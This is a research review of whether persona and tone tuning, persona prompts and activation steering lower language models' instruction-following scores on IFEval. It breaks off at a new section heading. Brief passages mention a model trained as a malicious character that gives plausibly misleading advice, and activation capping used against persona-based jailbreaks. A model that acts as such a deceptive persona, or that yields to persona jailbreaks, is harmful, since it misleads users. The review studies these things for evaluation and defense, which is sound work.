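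Even on these tests, the changes were not always small. Qwen2.5 7B lost about seven points on TruthfulQA with both the "loving" character and the "flourishing" one, which puts humanity's wellbeing first, and gained more than ten on WinoGrande. The malicious character scored worst, but its results are hard to interpret. Its constitution called for plausible but misleading advice, so some wrong answers may show that the model had learned the character well. Maiya and colleagues similarly point out that a character whose description mentions following or not following instructions could change instruction-following scores by design.

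In 2026 another group adapted this procedure to the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness. They tested the tuned models on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA, and often found little or no harm. They also varied the strength of the traits by scaling the LoRA matrices. When they applied five traits at once to Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU tended to fall as the combined strength rose, though not very predictably. Repeating this experiment with IFEval would directly test whether strengthening a style reduces instruction-following.

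That group also used a constitution to train a control model not to vary on any of the five traits. The control still apologised more often than the stock model when a user wrongly objected to a correct answer, and the increase was almost as large as the one from training for agreeableness. Most of the effect therefore came from the training procedure rather than the trait, which a comparison with the stock model alone would not have shown.

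In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and rewrote the models' replies to be warmer while keeping the content. They then trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten pairs. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average about seven percentage points higher than the original models'.

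The researchers then trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold and direct. Their error rates were at most three points higher than those of the original models, and sometimes much lower. The warm models' extra errors therefore probably came from the warmth and not from training in general. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K, which test general ability, also held up, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

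Ibrahim and colleagues did not run IFEval, so their study can't show whether warmth has a similar effect on verifiable instructions. Accuracy and instruction-following may well respond differently. A model that is too accommodating may agree with a sad user's false belief and still keep to a word limit. But the warm models' replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, which could make a maximum length easier to meet and a minimum harder. Running IFEval on the warm, cold and stock versions would be an easy way to find out.

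### Role-play models

The largest loss of a practical skill occurred in a role-play project. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from Kuaishou's GameMind Lab, describes training Qwen3-8B to play characters from a fictional world in a game. The lab had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play 25 characters in simulated chats, then trained all of Qwen3-8B's weights on those chats. It then tested function calling, in which a model uses outside software by writing a request in an exact format.

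Overall accuracy fell by about half, from 24.83 to 12.53, but some skills suffered much more than others. On the test's standard examples, the score for choosing the right function from several barely changed, from 95.5 to 94.5, while the score for making several calls in one reply fell from 93.0 to 0.5. The score for recognising when no available function was suitable fell from 79.7 to 9.0. The model seems to have kept its ability to write a call but learned to make one per reply, whatever the request. A later stage of training brought the overall score back to its original level.

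Function calling and IFEval both use a program to check for an exact format, so the result is a warning for anyone tuning a persona. But it is weak evidence about tone, because the training also taught the model a great deal about its fictional world. The lab trained every weight because, with LoRA, the model had easily learned the format of the dialogue but little of the lore.

Other role-play studies report no general harm, on evidence that could easily miss a loss of instruction-following:

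- *RoleCDE* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, two of the models from the human-like study, after both SFT and DPO for role-play. Most changes were small, but the four tests were GSM8K, MMLU, GPQA and TruthfulQA.
- *RoleMRC* (2025) gives a single average over nine general benchmarks and finds that all but one of its role-playing models kept their general abilities. A nine-point drop on one test would lower such an average by only one point.
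- *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did test instruction-following, with AlpacaEval 2, and reports no harm. In that test another language model judges the answers, so a pleasant reply that breaks a word limit may still do well.

In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues measured how fully a model takes on a character and how far its behaviour then shifts towards harm. Some models spoke consistently as a harmless character, Curie, with almost no such shift, so a deep persona doesn't have to change everything a model does. They didn't measure whether taking on a persona affects instruction-following.

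### What OpenAI reports about its releases

OpenAI has repeatedly presented ChatGPT updates as improving both tone and instruction-following. *GPT-5.1* (2025), its announcement of a model released that November, describes GPT-5.1 Instant as "warmer, more intelligent, and better at following your instructions". Stark Insider (2025) recounts the company's demonstration, in which a user asks the model always to respond with six words. The earlier GPT-5 acknowledged the rule and then rambled, while GPT-5.1 kept to it. A program could check this instruction, as in IFEval, but it applies to every later reply, whereas IFEval tests single requests. One example chosen by the company can't show how often either model follows such instructions.

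Similarly, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* that a June 2026 update made the model more conversational and also better at handling several requirements and constraints at once. In November, OpenAI began rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for ChatGPT's main chat tab. According to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, this version is also better at following instructions.

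These releases make it hard to believe that a warmer model must follow instructions less well than the one it replaces. They don't prove that warmth does no harm, because a new release usually differs from the last in many ways, and a lab can train for style and instruction-following together, which the small open-weight studies did not do. The same model might have followed instructions even better with less warmth, and only the lab could test that.

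What OpenAI means by following instructions may also differ from what IFEval measures. *I tried ChatGPT after OpenAI's quiet GPT-5.5 update* (Barlow, 2026) describes a change meant to help ChatGPT understand what users mean, not just what they type. This helps someone who asks for "about a page, no waffle". IFEval checks only the literal instruction, so a model that gets better at judging what people want could score no higher, or could lose points where it puts the purpose of a request above its exact wording.

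## Do personas set by prompt or by steering lower scores too?

Personas set by prompt or by steering sometimes lower scores too. Neither method changes a model's weights, so a lower score cannot come from forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability through later training. Four groups tested such personas between December 2025 and April 2026, with mixed results. Characters set by a prompt made models less accurate, and one kind of steering lowered IFEval scores modestly. Another kind of steering left performance intact, and a third seemed to raise scores by more than ten points, although much of that gain probably comes from a faulty baseline.

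### Characters set by a system prompt

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models: small and large versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system prompts cast each model as one of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the spaceship computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. Each prompt described the character and told the model to stay in role even if a user asked whether it was an AI. Each model's baseline was the same model without a persona.

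The instruction-following test used 294 prompts from IFBench, a harder benchmark similar to IFEval. One instruction is to use at least four different coordinating conjunctions, such as "and" and "but". In most conditions, the models were less accurate with a persona than without one.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues plot the gap without giving an average, but their analysis of model size allows a rough estimate. They sorted the models into three sizes, from the small version of each family to the large version to Gemini. The IFBench gap shrank by about 1.5 points with each step up, or about three points from the small models to Gemini. They also report that personas still put Gemini at a disadvantage. If that holds for IFBench, the small models probably lost at least three points on average, or about nine of the 294 prompts.

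The researchers also tested whether the gap changes during a long conversation. They had each model hold conversations of 102 exchanges, both with and without a persona. Some were interviews, with questions about the character's childhood or favourite book. Others used requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe. They cut each conversation at ten points, from no exchanges to all 102, and put the text up to each cut in front of every IFBench prompt.

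In the task conversations, the personas were significantly weaker by about the seventh exchange and never recovered, while in the interviews they weakened only near the end. IFBench accuracy fluctuated in the interviews and declined in the task conversations, but most changes from the starting level were not statistically significant. In conversations of under 60 exchanges, models with a persona were less accurate after an interview than after a series of tasks, but there was no clear difference in longer conversations.

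In the long task conversations, the accuracy gap between the models with and without a persona closed, but only because the models without one got worse. A long history lowers accuracy by itself, as the baseline shows, which could be why the models with a persona did not regain accuracy as the character faded. Comparing the two versions at the same length removes most of that effect, and the persona models' disadvantage then shrank as the character faded. A trade-off between persona and instruction-following would produce this pattern, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not set the strength of the persona themselves.

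A second test used general requests, such as converting a decimal number to binary, and another language model judged the answers. Models with a persona started behind on this test too, and caught up as the conversations grew longer. But when one researcher compared 50 pairs of answers by hand, the judge agreed with the researcher on only 58%, and guessing would give about 50%. The IFBench result is more reliable because a program scores the answers.

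It is harder to say what about the persona lowered the scores, because the baseline had no persona prompt and the models with a persona therefore had more instructions to follow. Some of these could conflict with the user's, such as the advice to "elaborate where appropriate" when the user wants a short answer. A baseline with a neutral system prompt of the same length would have shown how much of the loss came from the extra text.

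Some characters are also meant to be uncooperative. HAL 9000's description, for example, includes its refusal to obey an astronaut. Gemini, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, declined to give Minnie Mouse's home address, while Gemini without a persona explained that Minnie lives in a fictional world. A model that refuses in character is likely to fail formatting instructions too. Most developers want a much milder persona, such as a friendlier assistant, which may lower scores less.

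### A large gain from a low baseline

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, got the opposite result by steering individual neurons, the small units inside a model's layers. They looked for neurons that were active more often when a model expressed a trait strongly than weakly. While the model wrote its answers, they boosted the neurons linked to the wanted trait and suppressed those linked to its opposite. They created ten personas this way, one high and one low for each of the Big Five traits.

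The study tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on IFEval, using strict scoring. Averaged over the models, the score rose with every persona, by between 10.9 and 15.1 points. If steering really caused these gains, giving a model a persona would be an easy way to improve its instruction-following.

However, the unsteered scores are far too low. The table compares two of them with the scores Çalık and Akkus report for the same models. Çalık and Akkus's scores appear to be averages of strict prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy.

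| Score | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, unsteered | 39.9 | 44.6 |
| Çalık and Akkus, stock model | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| Prompt-level accuracy implied by the row above | about 70 | about 72 |

A difference in scoring explains only a little of this gap. Chen and colleagues do not say which of IFEval's scores they used, but they almost certainly used prompt-level scores. Llama's 39.93% is 216 of 541 prompts, rounded, and Qwen's 44.55% is 241 of 541, whereas no whole number of IFEval's 834 instructions gives 44.55%. The last row of the table converts the stock scores to prompt-level scores, assuming that a model meets every instruction with the same probability. This removes about four points from a gap of more than 30.

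Other measurements also make the steering study's baseline look wrong. Wang and colleagues measured 70.4 for stock Qwen2.5 7B, and Shanghai AI Lab measured 73.0. In the steering study, Qwen2.5 14B scored 41.4, three points below the 7B model. Larger models do not always score higher on IFEval, but both of the study's scores are so low that a problem with the test is more likely than a real weakness in the models.

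Chen and colleagues do not explain the low scores. They may have given the models bare prompts, without the markers that show a chat model where the user's message ends and its answer should begin. The model might then continue the user's text or fail to stop. They may also have set a tight limit on answer length, which would cut some answers off. Both explanations are guesses, but either fault could let steering raise the score without making the model better at following instructions. If unsteered answers ran on too long, for example, any steering that shortened them would have this effect.

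Llama passed 216 prompts without steering and 338 with its best persona, a gain of 122. The stock model should pass about 377 in a normal run with no persona, so even the best persona left Llama about 40 prompts short.

High and low settings of every trait, including extraversion, raised IFEval scores. If high extraversion itself improved instruction-following, low extraversion should not improve it too, so the gain more likely comes from disturbing the neurons in general. Boosting and suppressing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would test this, but the researchers report no such control.

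That disturbance was large. Every persona lowered the average score on BBH, the set of varied reasoning tasks, and low extraversion lowered it by 39.5 points. An intervention that harmed reasoning so much is unlikely to have made the models much better at following instructions.

Chen and colleagues correctly point out that steering must have caused the difference, because they ran every prompt with and without it under identical settings. But identical settings can still impair both runs, and a change that helps an impaired model may do nothing for one that runs properly. The gains may partly or wholly reflect the low baseline, and only a repeat with a normal baseline could show how much remains.

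They also tried choosing a persona for each prompt. For a new prompt, their method found the most similar earlier one and recommended every persona that had succeeded on it. This scored 62.96% on IFEval, against 62.48% for the best single persona. But the test had only 54 prompts, so the difference amounts to less than one prompt. The method was also scored as successful if any of the recommended personas succeeded, whereas a user would have to pick one without knowing which would work.

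### Steering the whole stream or three attention heads

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) started from a more ordinary baseline method, building their steering vectors much as Bas and Novak did. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist who expects to fail.

Such a vector is usually added to the residual stream, a running total of the layers' outputs. Every later layer reads from this total, so the vector affects everything the model computes afterwards. IFEval scores declined modestly as the researchers increased the steering strength. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by no more than half a point for every persona except the hallucinating one.

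Neither test showed how bad the answers had become. A judge model rated each answer's coherence from 0 to 100, and the ratings collapsed at strengths where IFEval scores had hardly changed. In one example, Qwen was steered toward humor while explaining how to recycle household items. Its coherence was 78 with no steering, 46 at a strength of 1 and 11 at a strength of 1.5. At a strength of 2, coherence fell to 2, and much of the answer was the word "like" repeated.

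Text like that could still meet a minimum word count or avoid a forbidden word. A steady IFEval score is therefore weak evidence that a steered model is still usable.

Izawa and colleagues then looked for a smaller part of the model to steer. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that gather information from earlier in the text. In both models, the researchers found that three heads in a single layer contributed heavily to producing most personas. They call these "style modulation heads".

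To test what the heads do, the researchers set the output of those in Qwen's layer 20 to zero while a system prompt asked for a persona. The persona weakened sharply, but the IFEval score did not fall. This suggests that style and instruction-following depend on at least partly separate parts of the model, so changing one need not weaken the other. The separation may be less clear in larger models, because the researchers found such heads spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

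Steering only these heads gave much more style than steering the residual stream for the same loss of coherence. For humour in Qwen, the average trait score could reach 60.7 out of 100 with the three heads and 17.8 with the residual stream while coherence stayed at 80 or above.

Narrow steering clearly protects coherence, but its benefit for IFEval scores is less certain. It preserved them best when steering suppressed a persona that the prompt had asked for. Most developers want the reverse, to add a persona under a neutral prompt. According to the main text, narrow steering then held up best for the humorous, passionate and defeatist personas, but sometimes did worse for the harmful ones. According to the caption to the IFEval chart, however, broad steering had the advantage when adding a persona, with no exception for the milder traits.

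### Holding a model to its default persona

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a project with researchers from Anthropic, used steering to keep a model in its usual persona. The team recorded the model's activations as it played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and as it answered normally. They subtracted the average over the roles from the normal average and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A low position on this axis means the model is behaving less like its default assistant.

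Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position for the model's activations along the axis, despite its name. If the minimum is 5, the method adds 2 to activations at 3 and leaves activations at 7 unchanged. The researchers applied it in eight layers of Qwen 3 32B and sixteen layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

They tested the models on all 541 IFEval prompts, a full emotional intelligence test, and samples from a knowledge test and a mathematics test. The best settings cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing performance, and some settings slightly raised scores on some tests. The floor was close to the average position of ordinary assistant answers, so it probably changed many activations during IFEval as well. An intervention can therefore change activations often without doing much harm.

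Lu and colleagues' result is less reassuring about IFEval in particular. They chose their settings by adding up the changes on all four tests, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. They also picked the best of many settings using the same tests on which they report success, which tends to overstate how well the chosen setting performs.

More importantly, capping pulls a model towards the style in which its developers trained it to follow instructions, while adding a new style usually pulls it away. So a pirate or vampire persona could still make a model worse at following instructions, even though capping does no harm. The capping result is also weak evidence about whether a warmer assistant would follow instructions less well.

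A floor calibrated on English text does not transfer to other languages, according to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026). Some IFEval prompts ask for an answer entirely in another language, so a badly placed floor could affect those prompts more than the rest.

### Why the results disagree

The results disagree partly because the methods differ. A persona prompt can conflict with the user's request, while steering adds no instructions but can disrupt the computation that produces the answer. A model prompted to play Lestat and a model steered toward extraversion could therefore break the same word limit for different reasons, so results for one method are a poor guide to the other.

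Steering strength matters too, and the studies have no common scale for it. A strength of 2 in the residual stream is a much larger intervention than a strength of 2 on three attention heads. Weak steering may leave IFEval unchanged, though strong enough steering will lower almost any score. Izawa and colleagues plotted scores over a range of strengths, so readers can see the decline. Chen and colleagues give one result for each persona, so readers cannot tell whether a lower strength would have kept the gain on IFEval and avoided the harm to reasoning.

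The choice of baseline can affect scores more than either prompting or steering. Lu and colleagues found that switching to faster software for running the models made scores on their tests 2 to 3% worse, which is about as large as the smallest gap that seems likely for the small models in the IFBench study. A developer who ran the stock model with one program and the persona with another could mistake the difference for a drop caused by the persona.

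The IFBench result is the best evidence here that a persona can lower a score with no change to the weights. A fine-tuned model that scores a few points below its parent may therefore still have the ability being tested, but use it less well while in character.

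## How can a change of style alone fail IFEval's checks?

A change of style can fail IFEval's checks in two ways. The new voice may add something an instruction forbids, such as a greeting before text that must come first. It may also make answers much shorter or longer, so they no longer contain what the prompt asks for. The first effect follows from how the checks work, and a single answer can show it. The evidence for the second comes from two studies that trained models on new facts or tasks, so applying it to tone is an inference.

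### A warm answer and three checks

Suppose a user asks "How do I keep basil alive indoors?" and adds three instructions of types that IFEval uses. The model must repeat the request before answering, use no commas, and end with the exact phrase "Fresh pesto is on its way." A model tuned to sound warm replies:

> Aw, I love that you're growing basil!
>
> How do I keep basil alive indoors?
>
> Put it on a sunny windowsill, and water it when the soil feels dry.
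>
> Fresh pesto is on its way.
>
> You've got this!

The advice is fine, but under the strict rule the answer fails all three checks. The greeting comes before the repeated request, the sign-off comes after the closing phrase, and both the greeting and the advice contain a comma.

The loose rule also checks the answer with its first or last line removed, and two of the three instructions then pass. Removing the greeting makes the answer start with the request, and removing the sign-off makes it end with the right phrase. The ban on commas still fails because the comma is in the advice, which remains in every version. The instruction-level score rises from zero to two out of three, while the prompt-level score stays at zero.

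A single line break can determine whether an answer with an added opening passes under the loose rule. The scoring script from Google Research (2024) splits the answer at line breaks. If the model greets the user and repeats the request on the same line, removing that line also removes the request, and the answer fails under both the strict and loose rules. An answer with a two-line sign-off also fails, because the script removes only the last line.

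| Habit | Instruction it breaks | Does the loose rule pass it? |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting on its own line | Repeat the request first | Yes |
| Greeting on the same line as the request | Repeat the request first | No |
| Repeating the request in a pirate's words | Repeat the request first | No |
| One-line sign-off | End with an exact phrase | Yes |
| Two-line sign-off | End with an exact phrase | No |
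| One-line greeting before the data | Answer only in JSON | Yes |
| One-line greeting outside the quotation marks | Put the whole answer in quotation marks | Yes |
| Commas throughout | Use no commas | No |
| Capital letters throughout | Write only in lowercase | No |

Many other checks pass with or without the chatter, because they only look for a required element anywhere in the answer. In Google Research's *instructions test* (2024), a file of sample answers with the expected result of each check, one answer opens with "Sure, here is a short template with 5 placeholders" and passes the placeholder check. Another passes the postscript check even though it goes on to ask whether the user has any other questions.

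### A new default or a failure to follow

A model that opens with a warm greeting fails to follow instructions only if the user has told it not to greet them. Otherwise, the greeting is just a change in the model's default, and most people who ask about basil won't mind it.

Some IFEval prompts explicitly forbid opening remarks. In one, from a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a software engineer with seven years of experience wants a résumé with each section explained. The prompt tells the model to repeat the request and adds, "Do not say any word before repeating the exact request." A model that still opens with "Congrats on seven great years!" has disobeyed, and a human reader would fail the response just as the program does.

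The loose rule would still pass that answer on this instruction if the greeting stood on its own line. A cheerful sign-off can be just as clear a violation, since Zhou and colleagues' standard wording for the closing phrase rules out any words after it. Software that expects JSON will usually reject an answer that starts with a greeting. Bold type in a postscript causes no such problem, but the loose rule passes both the bold type and the greeting.

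A developer can test whether a model drops a habit when instructed to. For example, they can count how many answers to 100 ordinary requests open with a greeting, then add an instruction to say nothing before the answer and count again. If the number falls from 90 to 3, the greeting is a default that the model can drop. If it falls only to 70, the model doesn't follow the instruction reliably, and tuning has weakened its instruction-following if the stock model does better. IFEval alone can't make this comparison because it doesn't also run each prompt without the instruction.

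A model can also keep a strong style while following a strict rule. Another copy of the prompts on Hugging Face includes one that asks for a travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style without commas, which is possible because the style doesn't require them. If the pirate-trained models kept writing like pirates where an instruction ruled it out, their lower scores partly reflect a real failure to follow instructions.

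The training data is one likely reason for such failures. If every example opens with a greeting and no prompt forbids one, the model has no examples of when to leave it out.

### The gap between strict and loose scores

The loose rule removes a first and last line, so comparing the strict and loose scores is a simple test for added greetings and sign-offs. Some gap is normal. In Zhou and colleagues' original results, the prompt-level score was higher under the loose rule by 2.4 points for GPT-4 and 3.9 points for PaLM 2 S. A developer should therefore look for a gap that widens after tuning.

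Suppose a model scores 74 under the strict rule and 77 under the loose one before tuning, and its strict score falls to 66 afterward. If the loose score falls only to 75, text at the start or end of the answers probably explains most of the strict drop. If the loose score also falls eight points, to 69, the cause is probably something else.

A style that puts more words in bold could also widen the gap, even without adding greetings, because the loose rule removes asterisks. To find the cause, a developer can score the answers with each edit separately. Google Research's script keeps only whether any version of an answer passed, so it needs a small change to record which one did.

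The new style can still be lowering scores even if the gap between strict and loose scores stays the same, because commas, capital letters and any greeting on the same line as the answer lower both scores equally. The gap is therefore more useful for confirming that a model adds openings and closings than for ruling out a conflict between its style and the checks.

This test could help explain the nine-point drops that Çalık and Akkus found in two of their models. They seem to have published only strict scores, so readers can't tell how much smaller the drops would be under loose scoring.

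### When answers shrink

Fine-tuning also changes how much a model writes. The model learns from its training answers when to stop as well as what to say. If those answers are brief, it may start to answer everything briefly.

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, found an extreme case of this. They trained three chat models of about 4 billion parameters separately on two sets of 9,600 questions and answers. One set covered facts from energy and engineering, and the other covered facts from recent biomedical articles. The answers in these sets averaged about 30 tokens, whereas the original models' answers to general requests averaged about 340.

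After ordinary fine-tuning, the median answer to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. Prompt-level strict accuracy fell by an average of 44.9 points across six cases, with individual drops of between 33 and 62 points. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU barely changed. The researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the given answer options, so the result suggests that the models kept their knowledge and changed how they answer.

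The breakdown by type of instruction shows that writing too few words explains at most a small part of the models' failures. The table gives the percentage of instructions that the models met under the strict rule. The last column is for models trained with the researchers' own method, which is meant to preserve the original way of answering.

| Type of instruction | Number | Stock models | Ordinary fine-tuning | With replay |
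|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 32 | 59.4 | 48.4 | 61.5 |
| Format, such as sections, lists or JSON | 36 | 89.8 | 35.2 | 90.7 |
| Start or end of the answer | 13 | 89.7 | 12.8 | 88.5 |
| Placeholders and postscripts | 12 | 100.0 | 23.6 | 94.4 |
| Repeat the request or give two answers | 16 | 72.9 | 10.4 | 60.4 |
| Language of the answer | 5 | 100.0 | 33.3 | 83.3 |
| Letter case | 23 | 84.1 | 63.8 | 83.3 |
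| Keywords | 44 | 81.8 | 50.8 | 78.4 |
| Punctuation | 14 | 90.5 | 81.0 | 86.9 |

The pass rate for length instructions fell by only 11 points, probably because short answers fail minimums but meet maximums. It fell by 55 to 77 points for instructions about format, placeholders and postscripts, the start or end of the answer, and repeating the request or giving two answers.

Shortness could indirectly cause some of these larger losses, since a 20-word answer has no room for twelve placeholders or two separate replies. But the models also met only 13% of the instructions about how to start or end, even though quotation marks around an answer add just two characters and a closing phrase adds a few words. They seem to have stopped following many of the prompt's instructions about presentation.

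In one of the researchers' examples, the prompt asks for a letter to a friend, entirely in lowercase, urging them to vote. Stock SmolLM3 wrote a 155-word letter and passed. The fine-tuned version wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." This failed because of the capital P, and an equally short answer in lowercase would have passed. The model had gone back to the form of its training answers, a single sentence with standard capitalization.

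### How closely length and failure go together

Shi and colleagues also compared 60 fine-tuned models, from ten training methods in each of the six cases. They divided each model's median answer length by its stock model's and compared this ratio with the change in IFEval accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both measures. Models whose answers stayed about the same length mostly kept their scores.

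Such a correlation can arise even if length itself does no harm. A training method that changes a model a lot will tend to both shorten its answers and damage other behaviors. The 60 results are also not fully independent, because they come from only three stock models and the same 120 IFEval prompts.

Comparing individual answers is more informative. For the prompts that the stock models had passed, the researchers sorted the fine-tuned models' answers by length relative to the stock answer.

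| Length compared with the stock model's answer | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| Less than 25% | 70% |
| 25–50% | 46% |
| 50–80% | 29% |
| 80–125% | 20% |
| More than 125% | 49% |

The last row is relevant to tone because a chatty style may well make answers longer. It has the fewest answers, 459 out of 5,280, but failures were clearly more common there than among answers of about the usual length. A modest change in length may do little, though. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained wrote replies about 84% as long as the original models' replies, which is within the range where failures were rarest.

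The same data suggest that length is not the only factor. When models from ordinary fine-tuning wrote answers of about the usual length, they still failed 43% of the time, compared with 10% for models trained with replay. The 43% figure rests on only 28 answers, but the difference is large. Shi and colleagues say that the figures pooled over all their training methods show where failures occur but do not isolate an effect of length.

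### Why protecting both length and score proves little

The researchers' own method, InstructReplay, starts before the fine-tuning. The stock model answers 9,600 general requests once, and the researchers save the answers. Each training step then uses 32 examples with new facts and 32 saved answers. On the saved answers, a penalty discourages the model from moving away from the stock model's predictions for each next token:

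total loss = loss on the new facts + 0.25 × difference from the stock model's predictions

The difference is zero when the two models predict the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The penalty therefore limits changes to how the model answers ordinary requests while still letting it learn the facts. With replay, IFEval accuracy fell by 2.6 points instead of 44.9, and the models learned the new facts about as well.

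Shi and colleagues also tried the penalty on other text, and in one variant they trained on saved answers from a different source. Length and accuracy recovered together.

| What the added training covers | Change in IFEval | Median length compared with stock |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 | 11% |
| The answers with new facts | −43.3 | 19% |
| Text the model wrote without any request | −14.2 | 62% |
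| Another source's answers to the general requests | −7.4 | 74% |
| The model's own answers to the general requests | −2.6 | 85% |

We would expect this pattern if short answers caused the failures, but replay preserves much more than length, including layout, openings and the way a model responds to a request for a format. A fifth of the 9,600 requests were also instruction-following tasks, so the model was trained on the skill that IFEval tests. Accuracy could have recovered because of that training rather than because the answers became longer again.

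One result suggests that length is not the whole explanation. Models trained on the other source's answers lost 4.3 points on a mathematics test, even though their solutions were the usual length. A direct test would change only length, for example by training on longer answers that contain the same facts. If IFEval scores then did not fall without replay, the length explanation would be much better supported.

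### The learning-rate study

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Its IFEval answers also became shorter, dropping from an average of 1,721 characters to 572, and its score fell by 9.4 points. The researchers suggest that the shorter answers may be one reason for the lower score.

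They wanted to reduce forgetting by changing the learning rate. Their schedule divides a base rate by the square root of the recent training loss, so training takes smaller steps while the model's predictions are still poor, and a loss four times as high halves the step. They compared this schedule with ordinary fine-tuning on three tasks, and the table shows the change in IFEval score in points.

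| Training task | Model | Ordinary schedule | Adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented authors | Qwen3-4B | −9.4 | +0.5 |
| Facts about invented authors | Llama 3 8B | −21.7 | 0.0 |
| Chemistry questions | Qwen3-4B | −17.6 | −4.4 |
| Chemistry questions | Llama 3 8B | −23.3 | +1.6 |
| Instructions in Galician | Qwen3-4B | −25.1 | 0.0 |
| Instructions in Galician | Llama 3 8B | −16.7 | 0.0 |

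The adaptive schedule largely prevented the losses, and the models learned the new tasks about as well. The exact figures deserve some caution, because Llama lost exactly 16.7 points under each of four methods after the Galician training. That would be very unlikely over 541 prompts and suggests a much smaller sample.

The study is weaker evidence about length than about learning rates. Prashant and colleagues report answer lengths for only one training run, which did not use the adaptive schedule. If the model trained with the adaptive schedule also gave short answers, length could not explain the drop in IFEval score under the ordinary schedule.

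Neither this study nor Shi and colleagues' trained a model for tone, so the size of their losses doesn't show how much instruction-following a model would lose by adopting a warmer voice. The same process could still occur in style tuning if the examples are much shorter than the model's usual answers. For example, a voice assistant might be trained on short answers because long ones are tiresome to listen to. Developers can check for this risk before training by comparing the length of their examples with that of the stock model's answers to the same prompts.

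### Telling the causes apart

Google Research's script already prints accuracy for each group and type of instruction, under both the strict and the loose rule. A developer who also records answer lengths should see different patterns for different causes of failure.

| Cause | Types that should fall most | Loose score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and sign-offs | Repeat the request, exact ending, quotation marks, JSON | Recovers much of the loss | Similar or slightly longer |
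| Habitual punctuation or capitals | No commas, lowercase | Recovers little | Similar |
| Much shorter answers | Minimum length, sections, placeholders, two answers | Recovers little | Much shorter |

A fall in the score for instructions about the start or end of an answer points to added greetings only if the loose score recovers it. In Shi and colleagues' study, this group had the largest fall, but the short factual answers in the training data are an unlikely source of cheerful greetings. Reading a few of the failed answers would confirm the cause.

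Length instructions also need to be split into minimums and maximums, because the script counts "at least 300 words" and "at most 100 words" as the same type. A model that starts writing less may fail more minimums and pass more maximums, leaving the reported figure almost unchanged.

A length plot uses only the prompts that the stock model passed. It shows how often the tuned model fails at each ratio of tuned answer length to stock answer length. If failures cluster among the much shorter answers, length or something that changes with it is probably involved. If the tuned model fails just as often when its answers are the usual length, the cause is probably something else.

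A rough count suggests that greetings and sign-offs could lower IFEval scores considerably. Shi and colleagues' 120 prompts contained 195 instructions, of which 29 concerned the start or end of the answer, repeating the request, or giving two answers. A model that always greeted and signed off, regardless of the prompt, could therefore lose up to 15 points of instruction-level accuracy on these instructions. The real loss would be smaller, because a greeting doesn't stop a model from giving two answers and stock models already fail some of these instructions. It could still account for much of a nine-point drop like those in Çalık and Akkus' study. Counting the greetings in their models' IFEval answers would show whether it did.

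## Does any fine-tuning lower IFEval, and can the loss be undone?

Further training often lowers IFEval scores even when it teaches no new style, so part of a drop after style tuning may be unrelated to the style itself. The size of the loss depends heavily on the training data and the learning rate. Developers can usually recover some of the loss, but the best-known method might also remove the new style.

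### Training on company documents

The best-known example comes from *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions. Its researchers further trained Qwen3-8B, a chat model that already followed instructions well, on the documents. They then tested it with questions about the documents and with IFEval.

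| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone lowered the model's IFEval score by 40 points. Documents contain no user and no request, so the model got no practice at following instructions. Style tuning usually trains on conversations, so the 45% figure is a poor guide to how much a warmer tone would lower the score.

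The mixed version is a closer match. The researchers made the chat data by having the original Qwen3-8B answer prompts from Tulu 3, a public set of chat and instruction-following requests. With at least 30% chat data, the model kept most of its ability to follow instructions, but no mixture preserved the original score, and neither did training on chat data alone. Training on Qwen3-8B's own answers preserved its chat abilities better than training on answers from the larger Qwen3-32B.

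IFEval scores fell during training with every mixture. When the researchers steadily lowered the learning rate, the score levelled off and then began to rise, but it never fully recovered. With LoRA, the model learned less about the documents and still lost instruction-following, which fits the drops that Çalık and Akkus saw with a low-rank LoRA.

### A model trained on its own answers

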